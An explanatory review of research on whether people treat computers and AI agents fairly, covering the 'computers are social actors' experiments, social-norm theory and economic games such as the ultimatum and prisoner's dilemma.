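# Do People Treat Machines Fairly or Exploit Them?

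## What would it mean to treat a machine fairly, and how can it be measured?

People share money with strangers, return favours and punish those who treat them badly, often even when doing so leaves them worse off. Since the 1990s psychologists and economists have studied whether people treat computers, robots and AI agents (programs that make their own decisions) the same way, and philosophers have debated whether anyone owes a machine such treatment. For example, suppose a driver in a slow queue sees another car waiting to join from a side road. Many drivers would stop and let it in. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ask what the driver would do if the waiting car drove itself and had no passengers.

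Giving way takes the same few seconds whether the other car has a driver or is empty. But a driver may glare if nobody lets him in, and the person who pushes past him may feel guilty. An empty car cannot glare and has no feelings to hurt. Drivers also count on one another for this kindness and, as LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021) points out, are outraged when others fail to return it.

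One view is that people carry their social rules over to machines, so the driver will tend to let the empty car in too. This view, known as "computers are social actors" (CASA), rests on experiments from the 1990s in which people applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers while knowing they were machines (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*). The rival mindless-machine view is that norms such as fairness do not apply to how people treat computers, because computers have no minds, so the driver will feel no obligation to let the empty car in. Yasseri and colleagues also suggest a mixture of the two, in which people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. These are all predictions about conduct, and no experiment can settle whether the driver would wrong anybody by pushing on.

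### Norms and the several meanings of fairness

*A taste for fairness* (Bicchieri, 2005) defines a social norm precisely enough to test. A rule of behaviour is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it provided they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they do not. A rule that depends only on the empirical expectation is a descriptive norm.

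The condition matters because people do not divide money equally at every opportunity, as someone with a fixed taste for equal shares would. Bicchieri cites an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each, and 74 per cent chose the equal split. In a second version, the stranger's share was hidden and could be either $1 or $5, though participants could look it up at no cost. In this version, 56 per cent took the $6 without looking. Bicchieri's interpretation is that participants cared about the norm as much as before, but could avoid the situation in which it applied because nobody expected them to look.

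Under this definition, a driver might not show courtesy to an empty car for several reasons. He may think that the rule about letting people in does not cover cars without people, or he may doubt that other drivers stop for such cars or that anyone expects him to. Bicchieri considers a similar case, in which one person divides money with a recipient who does not know that it is being divided, and predicts that a large majority would take the bigger share with a clear conscience. A machine that has no expectations resembles this recipient. But the definition refers to the expectations of a population, so a norm of fairness to machines could exist even if machines expected nothing. Other drivers could well come to expect courtesy towards driverless cars, if only to keep the junction moving.

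Fair treatment also covers several kinds of conduct, and a person might extend one of them to a machine but not the others. Sharing means giving up part of a gain to somebody who cannot demand it. Returning a favour means repaying a partner who has taken a risk or given something up. Punishing unfairness means sacrificing something of one's own to deprive a greedy partner of the gain. Guilt, by contrast, is a feeling that follows treating another unfairly, and experimenters usually measure it by asking people about it. A driver could be furious with a driverless car that cut in front of him and still feel no guilt about never letting one in. Research on mind perception, or how people attribute minds to things, separates agency (the capacity to plan and act) from experience (the capacity to feel). Punishment seems to make sense only against something with agency, while guilt seems to require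 a victim with experience.

### Five games

Economists and psychologists measure most of this with games played for real money. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) notes that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but a player who wants to look generous in a paid game has to give up money. Researchers usually compare players' choices with those of a purely selfish player, who cares only about his own earnings.

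In the dictator game, a player called the dictator receives, say, $10 and decides how much to give a second player, who cannot respond. The dictator gains nothing by giving, which makes the game a good measure of sharing. A selfish dictator keeps all the money. According to Thielmann and colleagues, dictators give away about 30 per cent on average, with roughly a third giving nothing, a third giving some but less than half, and a third giving half or more. They give much less if they had to earn the money first.

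The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the $10 to a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts one cent because it is more than nothing, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers one cent. Human proposers offer about 40 per cent on average. Responders hardly ever refuse 40 per cent or more, and they almost always refuse less than 10 per cent. A responder who rejects $2 gives up $2 to take $8 from the proposer, which is punishment in the sense above. The proposer's generosity is harder to interpret, because a selfish person who fears rejection will also make a decent offer.

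Bicchieri expresses the responder's choice as a formula. Let *x* be the offer, *N* the amount the responder believes the norm assigns to him, and *k* his sensitivity to the norm. Accepting an offer below *N* is worth *x* − *k*(*N* − *x*) to him and rejecting it is worth zero, so he accepts only if *x* is greater than *kN*/(1 + *k*). If *N* is $5 and *k* is 1, he rejects anything under $2.50. The formula allows two explanations for why a responder might accept a low offer from a program. He may believe that no norm governs what a program offers, so that *N* is zero, or he may recognise the norm but care less about it, so that *k* is small. Rejection rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A competing account, inequity aversion, holds that people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. It predicts a similar threshold, but one that depends only on the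 final payoffs and not on what the responder thinks is expected of anyone.

The trust game measures whether people return a favour. Both players start with, say, $10. The first sends any part of it to the second, the experimenter triples that sum, and the second returns as much as he likes. A selfish second player returns nothing, and a selfish first player, knowing this, sends nothing. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, cite a worldwide meta-analysis in which first players sent half their money and second players returned about 37 per cent of what they received. At those rates, a first player who sends $5 gets back $5.55, a gain of 55 cents. Karpus and colleagues used a simpler version with two choices for each player. The first can end the game with 30 points each or let the second decide, and the second then picks either 70 points each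 or 100 for himself and nothing for his partner. When people played with people, 74 per cent of first players let the second decide, and 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split. Only the second player's choice is evidence of fairness, because even an entirely selfish first player does better by trusting if he expects the second to return the favour.

In the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at once, without knowing what the other will do. The version that Karpus and colleagues used has these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

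| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Defect** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Defecting earns more points against a cooperator (100 instead of 70) and against a defector (30 instead of nothing), so a selfish player always defects. Two selfish players end up with 30 points each when they could have had 70. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. In this game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated with another person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same structure with a traffic example, in which two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they pass each other safely. Either can gain by pushing on while the other brakes, but if both push on,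 both have to stop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Bicchieri's argument that a norm of cooperation changes the game itself. On this account, a player who knows of the norm and expects the other to follow it ranks mutual cooperation above cheating a cooperator, and prefers to defect only against somebody who will also defect. A player facing a stranger must therefore estimate how likely the stranger is to follow the norm. This complicates measuring fairness, because somebody who cooperates less with a certain partner may expect less cooperation from that partner, or may expect just as much and be more willing to take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues therefore had participants predict the partner's choice as well as make their own. That prediction measures only the empirical expectation. To measure the normative one, an experimenter has to ask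 what participants think others believe they should do, as several experiments with people described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy did.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four people have $10 each and can pay any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each player gets back only 50 cents of every dollar he pays in, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four pay in everything, each leaves with $20. If one keeps his $10 while the other three pay in everything, he leaves with $25 and they leave with $15 each. In repeated rounds, contributions usually start high and then fall. Bartoš and Levely attribute the decline to conditional cooperation: many people contribute as long as others do, but aim slightly below the group's average, which lowers the average. Cooperation can last if members can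 pay to punish those who hold back.

People thus depart from purely selfish play in all five games, even with strangers. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) explore the idea that people do so because they bring social norms into the laboratory, and that players differ because some are more sensitive to norms than others. If that is right, a game with a machine tests whether people still apply those norms when the stranger is a program.

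### Changing only the label

Most of the figures above come from one-shot games, in which two anonymous players meet once. In a repeated game, as Bicchieri explains, generosity may be self-interested. A selfish proposer can be kind now to receive kindness later, and a selfish responder can reject a low offer to get better offers later. One-shot games remove these motives, and they fit the driver at the side road, who will probably never meet that car again. Repeated games let researchers watch partners adapt to each other. The distinction can be less clear with machines, because a participant who believes that a program learns from each of his choices has a reason to teach it, even if he will never face it again.

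The basic design keeps the partner's behaviour the same and changes only the partner label, meaning what participants learn about who or what they are facing. Otherwise, people might treat a program differently because it plays differently. Karpus and colleagues had their AI agent copy the choices that people had made in the same game, and told one group of participants that they were playing with an AI system and another group that they were playing with a person. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) showed each participant an icon of a human or an AI for two seconds before every offer in an ultimatum game. A difference between the groups, or between rounds with a human icon and rounds with an AI icon, is then a response to the label.

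The design often involves deception. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Yasseri and colleagues describe, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave some participants true information about their partner and others false information. This let them separate the effects of the partner's behavior from the effects of participants' beliefs about what the partner was. This arrangement is the most informative, but it requires lying to people. Karpus and colleagues avoided a false description by telling participants that the AI was being developed to reason like humans, which was accurate, given that it reproduced human choices. But such a description is hardly neutral, because it may suggest a more human partner than most people would otherwise imagine.

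Small stakes are another weakness. In the games of Karpus and colleagues, a point was worth two cents, so cheating a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma earned an extra 60 cents. Treiman and colleagues paid participants 5 per cent of their earnings from one round, drawn at random from 24, so rejecting an offer of $1 cost five cents, and only if that round was drawn. In games between people, Bicchieri reports that raising the pot from $10 to $100 did not make responders less likely to reject low offers, and that some still rejected them when the stakes reached three months' earnings. Fairness towards machines may be less robust, since someone might treat a program fairly when it costs five cents but not when it costs fifty dollars.

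The most awkward problem is that participants may not believe what they are told about their partner. They may doubt that the "person" exists, or suspect that someone is steering the "AI". Comprehension tests do not help much. In their later study, Karpus and colleagues excluded 217 of the 1,163 people who logged in because they failed such a test, but the questions were about points and earnings, which participants can calculate correctly without believing the description of the partner. Other participants may hardly notice the label. Treiman and colleagues report a suggestion that some studies of the ultimatum game disagree because they gave the partner's nature too little emphasis. Doubt and inattention both tend to make the two conditions seem more alike to participants, so they are more likely to hide a real difference than to produce a false one. If people in an experiment treat "human"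 and "AI" partners alike, it may therefore be because they treat people and machines equally, or because they doubted or overlooked the label.

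## Why did researchers conclude that people treat computers as social actors?

The claim that people treat computers as social actors comes from experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University ran in the 1990s. The group drew on decades of psychological research into how people behave towards one another. Reeves and Nass describe their method in *The Media Equation* (1996). The researcher takes a published rule about people, such as that people like those who praise them, and replaces one of the people with a computer. The rule then predicts that people will like computers that praise them. To test this, the researcher repeats the original experiment with a computer in place of the human tutor who gave the praise. By the time of the book the group had thirty-five studies of computers, television and other media, and Reeves and Nass concluded that "media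 equal real life".

The first results came from *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), which reported that experienced users found praise for a computer more valid when it came from another computer than when it came from the computer itself, just as people discount self-praise. But the two experiments that bear most on fairness concern politeness and returning favours.

### Politeness

People tend to give kinder answers when someone asks about himself than when a third party asks about him. A mayor who asks a voter how he is doing will probably hear that he is doing well, while a pollster who asks the same voter may hear something less flattering. If people treat computers the same way, they should rate a computer more positively when they answer on that computer than when they answer on a different one. Their answers on the same computer should also vary less, because polite answers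 are much alike.

For the first experiment, Reeves and Nass invited 22 people, one at a time, to work with a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each fact it asked how much the participant already knew. Participants believed that their answers affected what they would see next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. They then took a test, and the computer marked it and displayed a message praising its own performance as a tutor. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, while the other half crossed the room and answered identical questions on a different one.

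Those who stayed gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", and their answers varied less. In the group's 1994 version, which had ten students in each condition, the averages were 5.6 for those who stayed and 4.5 for those who moved, according to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). When Reeves and Nass revealed their prediction, all the participants insisted that they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

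Reeves and Nass then replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, in case its position in the room had caused the difference, and got the same pattern. They got it again with computers that spoke, and people were no more polite to these than to computers that used text. They inferred that people need very little prompting to respond socially. However, all these versions compare people who answer on a machine that has just praised itself with people who answer elsewhere. The praise may have had more influence on those still looking at the screen that displayed it, which would also make their answers more alike. To separate this effect from politeness, the experimenters would have needed a computer that asked for an evaluation without praising itself first.

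### Returning favours

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people apply to computers the rule that they should help those who help them. They randomly assigned 76 participants to four groups. In the first task, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. It gave half the participants very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. In the second task, participants could compare as many or as few colours on the screen as they liked, supposedly to help the computer build a palette matched to human vision. Half did this on the computer that had run their search and half on another, identical computer.

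Among participants who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who changed computers made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked for longer, 104 seconds compared with 60, and said they felt happier. A good mood after a successful search cannot explain the difference, because both groups had received the same help. The disruption of moving to another machine cannot explain it alone either, because the effect of moving depended on how useful the search had been. Fogg and Nass also found signs of retaliation. After a mediocre search, people who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than people who changed.

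Their claim that grateful participants did better work is weaker, because they measured quality by the number of correct answers, 4.47 against 3.19. Somebody who makes nearly twice as many comparisons will probably get more right without taking more care.

An attempt to reproduce the main result failed. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, had students at the University of Utah rank items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. A computer then gave them either relevant information and a score of 47 out of 50, or irrelevant information and a score of 13. The computer's helpfulness made no significant difference to how many sets of colours they later ranked for it. Agreeable people, whom the researchers had expected to be the most generous, did less for the helpful computer than disagreeable people did. But the test was noisy, because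 the researchers analysed only 54 people and the number of rankings varied enormously among them, even after seven people who did exceptionally many were excluded. Every participant also stayed with the same computer, so the study lacked the comparison Fogg and Nass had relied on.

A third experiment from Stanford suggests why people might cooperate with a computer. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, gave 56 students the desert problem and a computer that always disagreed with their rankings to the same extent. They told some students that they and the "blue computer" formed the blue team, and some that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. The team name had no effect. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, described themselves as more cooperative and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. But a student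 whose evaluation depends on the computer's work has a selfish reason to cooperate with it, whether or not they see it as a social partner.

### Mindless responses

Participants in these experiments behaved as if computers deserved consideration but denied doing so. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) explain this as mindless behaviour, in which people respond socially out of habit without considering whether the partner warrants it. A computer presents words, takes turns and fills a role that people usually fill, such as tutor. These cues set off a script, a routine that people have practised so often that they follow it without thinking. They give a polite answer or return a favour and don't ask whether a computer can appreciate either.

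Nass and Moon count politeness and reciprocity among these overlearned behaviours. They also give examples of people applying categories without examining them. People applied gender stereotypes to computers, and thought that a television set presented as a specialist showed better programmes than one presented as a generalist. Judging a television set does not involve courtesy, so these examples support the idea that people have a general tendency to act on labels and cues.

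On this account, someone can sincerely hold the mindless-machine view and still behave as CASA predicts. Such a person would say, if asked, that norms such as fairness do not apply to computers, but would be polite to one a minute later. The two views' predictions conflict only about behavior, so asking people whether they owe a computer anything is a poor way to choose between them.

Reeves and Nass explain the same behaviour by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain evolved to treat anything that acts socially as a person automatically. This is compatible with the idea of learned scripts, but people can replace a learned habit as they get used to computers, whereas an evolved reaction should hardly change within a generation.

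### Did the Stanford group rule out other explanations?

The simplest alternative explanation is that participants knew little about computers and thought the machines had feelings. Reeves and Nass answered this objection well by choosing people who used computers every day, many of whom wrote programs. Their experience also counts against sincere anthropomorphism, the belief that a machine really has human qualities. Nass described the results as anthropomorphism in 1992, but he and Moon later rejected the term because participants did not hold that belief.

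Participants might also have been pretending, as people do when they enjoy a film, or trying to give the experimenters the result they wanted. Reeves and Nass reply that nobody reported pretending and nobody guessed that the study was about politeness. But they also discount participants' denials of having been polite, because they hold that people cannot observe their own social responses to computers. If introspection is so unreliable, a participant's report that he was not pretending is weak evidence too. Participants may also have denied being polite out of embarrassment, since an experienced programmer would probably be embarrassed to admit sparing a computer's feelings.

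The most interesting rival explanation is that people are polite to the programmer, with the computer as a stand-in. Reeves and Nass again point out that no participant reported thinking of a programmer. Their better argument is that participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both, yet were not equally polite on each machine, as they should have been if they were being polite to that person.

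In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) tested whether people think of the programmer when they use a computer. All participants in their first study had the same interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people already think of the programmer, the two groups should respond alike. They responded differently, which suggests that people do not ordinarily have a programmer in mind. This leaves open how people would act if they knew that a particular person would gain or lose by their choice, as in later experiments with a human beneficiary.

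The group therefore had good evidence that participants were not acting out of ignorance or responding to the programmer, but weaker evidence that they were not pretending or trying to please the researchers. The group also had little direct evidence that the responses were mindless, and inferred this from the gap between what participants did and what they said. Reeves and Nass write that people can treat a computer as a mere tool if they make an effort, but tend not to when they are tired or distracted. This claim is testable, but the politeness experiments did not vary how tired or distracted participants were.

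### Comparing computers with people

A more basic limitation of the politeness and reciprocity experiments is that no participant dealt with a person. Participants distinguished between two computers as they might have distinguished between two people, so the researchers concluded that people apply the same rule to both. But a rule can apply less strongly to computers than to people. Someone who doubles his effort for a helpful computer might triple it for a helpful person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, point out that many CASA studies lacked a human comparison, and that those with one tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers.

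Aharoni and Fridlund gave forty students a mock job interview over a loudspeaker and varied only what they told them about the interviewer. They told half the students that it was a person in another laboratory and the other half that it was an artificially intelligent computer. Both groups heard ten questions in a recorded voice, distorted enough to pass for either. Judges then coded hidden-camera video without knowing which group they were watching. Students smiled during 13 per cent of questions with the "human" and 8 per cent with the "computer", and they kept talking to fill a silence during 47 per cent of questions with the "human" and 28 per cent with the "computer". Yet the two groups rated the interviewer about equally likeable and expert, and reported similar emotions. Aharoni and Fridlund think that the smiles were messages to the interviewer rather than signs of happiness, and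 that students saw less point in sending them to a machine.

This result is awkward for CASA because the politeness experiment relied on ratings, and here ratings showed no difference, although behaviour did. The study was small, though, and the researchers had to discard several behavioural measures because the data were unsuitable. Only about a third of the students in the "human" group believed that their interviewer was human, while 90 per cent of the "computer" group believed that theirs was a computer. This doubt should have made the groups more alike, so it probably does not explain the difference in their behaviour.

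Other experiments found that people treated computers and humans more equally. Kiesler, Sproull and Waters (1996), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment on Cooperation With People and Human-Like Computers*, let participants discuss the game with their partner first, and most then proposed to cooperate. They kept their promises to a text-only computer about as often as to a person, but broke them more often when the computer was more human-like. This is the opposite of what one would expect if human-like cues trigger social behaviour. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023) reports little difference between human and AI partners. With either kind of partner, about 60 to 80 per cent of participants promised to cooperate and did so when their partner made and kept the same promise. Promises may matter, since participants usually can't make any in the games where later researchers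 found less cooperation with AI agents.

The most surprising support for CASA came from two researchers who expected to find the opposite. Kennelly and Fantino (2007), in *The Sharing Game*, gave students twenty choices such as this one:

| | Student receives | Other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-paying option** | 7 points | 9 points |
| **Lower-paying option** | 5 points | 3 points |

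Kennelly and Fantino told half the students that the other player, which was passive, was a person in the next room, and told the rest that it was the computer running the game. They predicted that students would take the higher-paying option more often with a computer, since there is no reason to mind a computer getting more. But the 200 students whose results they analysed took it 49 per cent of the time with a "person" and 48 per cent with the computer. Half the students earned seven cents a point, and the money did not produce a gap either. In a second experiment, with 136 students and instructions that avoided the words "game" and "player", the figures were 61 and 57 per cent, not a significant difference.

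Students paired with a computer behaved no differently from those paired with a "person". Disbelief probably does not explain this, because the researchers had dropped students who were certain that no other person existed, and dropping everyone with any doubt made no difference. Yet 59 of the students paired with a "person" said they would have chosen differently with a computer, which supports the Stanford group's suspicion of what people say about themselves.

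But the students were probably not being fair to the computer. The option that paid a student most also paid the other player most. A student who always chose it earned $10.08 and left the other player with $13.44. The most common pattern was to aim for roughly equal totals, and a student who made them exactly equal ended with $8.40, as did the computer. That student gave up $1.68 to reduce the computer's total by $5.04. This fits inequity aversion, specifically a dislike of being behind. One participant explained that they "didn't want the computer getting more than me". People may compete with a computer as readily as with a person and still be unwilling to give it anything.

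### Do the findings still hold?

Reeves and Nass claimed that the media equation applies to everyone and that people cannot avoid it by thinking. Heyselaar tested this by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original script and an ordinary desktop computer. Participants rated the computer 5.7 on average, whether they answered on that computer or on another one next door. The ratings varied about as much in one group as in the other.

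Heyselaar proposes that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, and a computer that commented on its own teaching would have been a novelty. Heyselaar cites later studies that found social responses to a voice navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on deciding afterwards which technologies were still new, since robots, for instance, have to count as new in 2016 and familiar five years later.

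The original experiment had only ten people in each condition, so it could easily have exaggerated a small effect or found one by chance. That would explain the failed replication as well as novelty does, and the new study cannot show that novelty makes the difference because it included no unfamiliar technology. Heyselaar chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could have missed a small one. Participants who were used to cloud storage may also have assumed that the first computer could access their answers anyway. Still, the failure rules out an effect as large as the original one among people like these, and it is hard to reconcile with an evolved reaction that experience cannot alter.

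Later theorists have tried to specify when people respond socially. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) criticize CASA for lacking explicit, testable propositions and propose a successor called "media are social actors". They divide social cues into two groups. Primary cues are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape, and any one of them should be enough to produce a social response. Secondary cues are language, size, movement and a mechanical voice, which may or may not produce one. Lombard and Xu also bring back anthropomorphism, which they think can be mindless or deliberate.

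This makes the failed replication less surprising, since a desktop computer showing text has only secondary cues. But it fits the older evidence poorly. Reeves and Nass found that adding a voice did not increase politeness, and people in Kiesler and colleagues' experiment were less faithful to the more human-like computer.

Another revision, summarised in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, holds that people who spend enough time with machines develop separate scripts for dealing with them, and that these gradually replace the scripts they learned with people. On this view, a person could respond to a chatbot out of habit and still treat it unlike a person, because the habit was learned with machines. Researchers who study language models disagree about which script to expect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's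 result for desktop computers but predicts that CASA will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and their social cues are richer.

### Courtesy is cheap

Reeves and Nass remark that being polite requires very little sacrifice, and this is true of nearly everything their group measured. A participant who rated a computer 5.6 instead of 4.5 lost nothing. Those who returned a favour in Fogg and Nass's experiment gave up about 44 seconds more than those who had changed computers, and they had already agreed to spend time in the laboratory. Money was at stake in the Sharing Game, but nobody could give up money to benefit the computer. People do not always extend even small acts of consideration to machines. *One size fits all?* applied a test of social mindfulness to robots, meaning small considerate acts such as leaving the next person a choice. Participants were less considerate to robots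 than people are to one another, even after the researchers had adapted the task to suit robots.

Being fair to a computer usually means giving up more than being polite to one does. In the dictator game, a player who splits $10 equally with a computer loses $5, and in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a program gives up the extra points he could have earned by cheating it. Nass and Moon's account gives some reason to expect less generosity in these games than in the politeness experiments. People can act out of habit as long as they have no reason to examine what they are doing, and Reeves and Nass accept that people can reason their way out of a social response with some effort. Money gives them a reason to make that effort. A driver may thank his navigation system without thinking, but when he is late and the queue is long, he may notice that the car waiting at the side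 road is empty and decide not to let it in.

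## Do people punish a machine for an unfair offer?

Unlike politeness, rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game costs the responder real money. It punishes the proposer only if the proposer minds losing their share, and a computer has no use for money. The mindless-machine view therefore implies that people will accept any offer from a computer, while CASA implies that they will reject a low offer from a computer as they would from a person.

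### Low offers from people and computers

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey (2003) scanned the brains of 19 responders as they considered offers from people and from a computer. Each participant first met ten supposed partners, then received one offer from each and ten from a computer. Every offer divided $10. Half were equal splits, and the rest gave the participant $3, $2 or $1. Sanfey fixed all the offers in advance, so the people and the computer appeared to offer the same amounts.

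Participants accepted every equal split and nearly every offer of $3. They rejected offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often from a person than from the computer, though they rejected some of the computer's offers too. The evidence is thin because each participant saw each of these offers only twice from each kind of partner, which makes 38 decisions about $2 from a person and 38 about $2 from the computer. Participants had also met the ten people and saw a photograph of each before the offer appeared, so a low offer from one of them may have upset participants more than the same offer from an anonymous stranger would have.

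The scans suggest that emotion explains the difference. The anterior insula, a brain region that is active during pain and disgust, responded more strongly to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer. It also responded more strongly to offers of $1 than to offers of $2, and participants with stronger responses rejected more of the unfair offers. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep to a goal, responded about equally whether participants went on to accept or reject an offer. Sanfey interprets this as a contest between an emotional urge to resist unfairness and the goal of making money. But the insula is also active when people are hungry or thirsty, so its activity does not prove that participants were angry.

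Van 't Wout and colleagues (2006) measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, while 30 students played as responders. Skin conductance was higher for unfair offers and was associated with rejecting them, but only when the offers came from people.

People reject some unfair offers from computers, which they would not do if they rejected offers only out of anger and computers did not make them angry. *No Fair! Ultimatum Game rejection rates for human-computer interactions* (Baker, Cabrera and Joy, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants chatted online with a partner and then received an offer of $2 out of $10. Preliminary results suggested that they would rather lose real money than let an artificial partner keep $8, even when the experimenters had made it very obvious that the partner was artificial. However, the chat may have made the program seem more like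 a person, and because participants received only this offer, it is hard to tell how much the unfairness mattered.

Swiderska, Krumhuber and Kappas (2019), in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Computers in the Ultimatum Game*, varied the fairness of the offers. Participants played only with computers, some presented as computer agents and others as ordinary machines. Participants accepted almost all equal splits, and fewer offers as the splits became less fair. Yet the researchers found no evidence of a matching emotional response. Since nobody played with a person, it is unclear whether the same measurements would have detected anger at a human proposer. But van 't Wout and colleagues did detect arousal with human proposers and not with computers, so it is plausible that people can reject a computer's offer without being upset.

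### Why reject a computer's offer at all?

A responder who refuses $2 from a computer gives up money to punish something that cannot feel the loss. He might do so out of habit, as Nass and Moon's account of mindless responses suggests. Someone who has learned to reject insulting offers might turn one down before considering who made it. Or he might refuse out of self-respect. In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does, so only the responder loses money by refusing, yet about 40 per cent of people still reject unfair offers. Some participants may also simply suspect that a person is behind the computer, or not care much about a few dollars.

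Economists have mostly debated whether responders object to unequal outcomes or to the intentions behind them. The best-known outcome-based theory is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequity aversion. Suppose the responder would get *x* and the proposer *y*. If the responder is behind, the split is worth *x* − *a*(*y* − *x*) to him, where *a* is how strongly he dislikes being behind. If he is ahead, it is worth *x* − *b*(*x* − *y*), where *b* is how strongly he dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a* and less than 1.

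Rejecting an offer is worth zero. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − *a*(8 − 2), or 2 − 6*a*, so the responder rejects it if *a* is greater than 1/3. The same calculation works for other offers:

| Offer out of $10 | Value to the responder | Rejected if *a* is greater than |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 − 8*a* | 1/8 |
| $2 | 2 − 6*a* | 1/3 |
| $3 | 3 − 4*a* | 3/4 |
| $4 | 4 − 2*a* | 2 |

In general, he rejects anything below 10*a*/(1 + 2*a*) dollars. This threshold approaches $5 as *a* grows but never reaches it, so even somebody who hates being behind accepts an equal split. The model also implies that nobody rejects a generous offer. An offer of $8 out of $10 is worth 8 − 6*b*, which is positive when *b* is less than 1. People respond to human proposers in roughly this way. *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers* reports that 63 responders rejected 44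 per cent of offers that gave them less than the proposer and under 3 per cent of the others.

The formula doesn't include who proposed the split or why. According to intention-based theories, this is a mistake, because people reject a low offer to punish the proposer for choosing to be unkind. Sally Blount tested this in 1995. Some of her responders believed that the other player had proposed the split, and others believed that a random device had picked it. The other player received the rest of the money in both cases, so the outcomes were the same. Responders were willing to accept considerably less from the device than from a player who stood to gain. According to LessWrong's entry on the *ultimatum game*, people are also far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the proposer could not have offered more. Intentions therefore matter, but some of Blount's responders still turned down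 low amounts from the device, which only a dislike of the outcome seems to explain.

When Blount's random device picked an unequal split, another person still got the larger share, but when a computer proposes one and keeps the rest, there is usually no such person. Inequity aversion's prediction therefore depends on whether the responder counts the computer's $8 as somebody's gain. A responder who does should reject a computer's offers as often as a person's, while one who counts only what people receive is not behind anyone and should accept even one cent. Kennelly and Fantino's students gave up points to stop a computer getting further ahead, which suggests that at least some people do count a computer's winnings.

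Intention-based theories predict that people will accept any offer from a program they think has no intentions, whoever gets the money. If they think the program chose to be greedy, they may punish it much as they would a person. Sanfey's results fit a mixture of the theories, in which people reject some offers because they dislike getting less than the other side, and reject more when they also blame someone for it.

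### AI proposers

*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) found the opposite of Sanfey's result. Over 21 rounds, participants rejected disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a person, and reported feeling worse after receiving them. This might be because people more easily attribute intentions to a program that can hold a conversation than to the computer in Sanfey's experiment. Participants were also less likely to reject offers that favoured them when these came from an AI, as if taking more than their share mattered less when an AI lost out.

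But newer technology cannot be the whole explanation, because Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) found in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* that people were more tolerant of an AI. Participants played a single round for real money, in which the proposer offered them 10 cents and kept 90, according to Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*. Those who thought the proposer was an AI were significantly more likely to accept. In an earlier study, Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza had asked people whether a typical decision-maker relies on feeling (1) or reason (9), and the average answer was 8.35 for an AI and 4.33 for a person. They argue that people become more rational when they consider their partner rational, and the difference in these beliefs statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance. However, someone who thinks that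 an AI merely calculates may accept its offer because he does not feel insulted, as an intention-based theory would predict.

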